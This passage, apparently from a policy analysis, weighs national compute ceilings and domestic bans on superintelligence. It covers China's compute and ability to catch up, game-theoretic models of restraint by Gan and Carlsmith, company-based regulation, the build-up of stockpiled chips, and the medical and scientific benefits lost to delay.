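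These limits matter much more under a high ceiling than under a low one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 105,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. At 40% of peak speed, it would take nine months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP but less than three days to complete one of 10^25. China could combine several sites for the larger run, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit. Export policy could also narrow the hardware gap. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

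When the leading country stops, its followers also have less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that halts while a rival six months behind carries on. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes the rival needs 12 months to catch up. This implies that about 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

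Gan finds that restraint in one country can raise the risk for the world. Two domestic rules in the model, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before new AI models are allowed to help with research, lower the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe but raise the global probability. They slow the leader late, when AI models are already very capable and the rival can catch up. The result depends on assumed numbers, including that the rival learns about safety half as fast as the leader. It is a reason to worry about the timing of a national limit, but not a basis for predicting what China would do.

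### Acting first at home

Supporters of a domestic ban mostly accept that it would not be enough. ControlAI calls national prohibition a first step toward an international agreement. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, likewise argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states. Sobel concedes that his bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself.

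ControlAI's *How to Help* also argues that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain no advantage and would only cause the catastrophe first. A government that believes this has no reason to exploit another country's restraint. But the argument covers only superintelligence, and a compute ceiling would also stop less capable models that a rival could control and use for hacking or weapons research.

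ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes an American ban on new data centres partly because such a ban would not stop superintelligence. There is some tension in this position, because an American ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop foreign developers either. But it would at least prohibit the dangerous activity itself in the country where most of it happens.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, analyzes whether restraint can spread. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race lowers the risk by racing too, but one that expects restraint would add 40 percentage points by racing. Because each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, a domestic ceiling could help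 by making a promise of restraint believable.

The example works only if both governments take the danger seriously, and Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't may race regardless of what the other does. The evidence on whether China takes it seriously is mixed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi has called for AI to remain under human control. It also describes China's strategy as competitive and, like Washington's, focused more on who may have AI models than on what the models do.

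Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international restraint. He calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. He still thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. He worries that restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or help authoritarian governments gain on their rivals.

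The Alliance for Secure AI, which asked for "a more measured approach" than the Sanders and Casar bill, prefers to start with an agreement between the US and China. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had already called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Starting with a deal avoids the risk of restraining only one side, but it does not slow frontier AI while the two governments negotiate. Casar responds to people who want to wait for a treaty that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it will accept.

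### Methods the ceiling misses

A company that cannot enlarge its training runs can use its chips for experiments, synthetic data or longer reasoning. Moving compute into experiments would give only a modest boost at first. If the final run had taken a fifth of a laboratory's research compute and experiments the rest, moving that fifth to experiments would increase their compute by a quarter. Later growth in the number of chips would matter more, and a ceiling on single runs doesn't restrict it. Barnett similarly concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

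Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating companies instead of models. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and compare their approach to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. If a developer used a large model to find a better architecture, then trained a small but powerful successor with it, officials enforcing a compute rule would have to decide whether the successor inherits the large model's status. A company rule would cover the developer either way, and inspectors could also examine how it protects its algorithms and guards against sabotage by insiders.

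A company rule of this kind would not slow the frontier by itself, because Ball and Ramakrishnan propose only whom to regulate and leave the duties open. Lawmakers could limit the total research compute of the companies it covers, which would restrict experiments that a ceiling on single training runs doesn't cover, but the two don't propose this. Like any rule that applies only to companies that spend heavily, such a limit would miss a small company that reproduced a dangerous model cheaply.

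### Stockpiled chips

Chips keep accumulating under a ceiling because companies need them to serve customers. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow 36-fold over a three-year ceiling, and threefold annual efficiency gains would multiply effective compute by another 27. If the law then expired and one developer used its share of the new chips at once, effective compute could jump nearly a thousandfold in a single generation of models.

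Without the ceiling, effective compute would have grown even more over the same period, about 3,400-fold at the simple model's rates. But it would have grown in stages, and people could have tested each generation before the next. Carlsmith counts this kind of build-up under a ceiling among the ways restraint can do harm. He prefers a series of stages, with safety standards for each, to one long pause. A statute could do this by raising the ceiling gradually, so that no training run could use more than, say, three times the compute of the last approved one.

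Stockpiling also makes it harder to turn a national ceiling into a treaty. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months during a pause that both countries observe. After two years, the rival would need less than six months to catch up if it cheated, down from 12 months at the start. The other country would have less time to react, so it would have to spend more on monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile to both after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to nearly 32 months.

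### Lost benefits

ITIF also objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices because of risks it considers largely speculative. A ceiling would allow existing models and many specialised scientific ones, so it would not end medical progress with AI. But in the simple model, an advance that needed two more years of frontier progress would arrive about three years late. Aguirre hopes that controllable tools could supply most of the benefits in the meantime, while Carlsmith expects more of the benefits to be lost.

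Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this. He assumes restraint that works everywhere, though, and one country's ceiling might do little to delay dangerous systems abroad.

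The rivalry and lost-benefit objections also weaken each other. If Chinese developers quickly matched American ones, patients would still get most of the new treatments, though somewhat later and from different companies. If Chinese developers could not keep up, the ceiling would slow frontier AI everywhere, and China would gain much less from it than ITIF fears.
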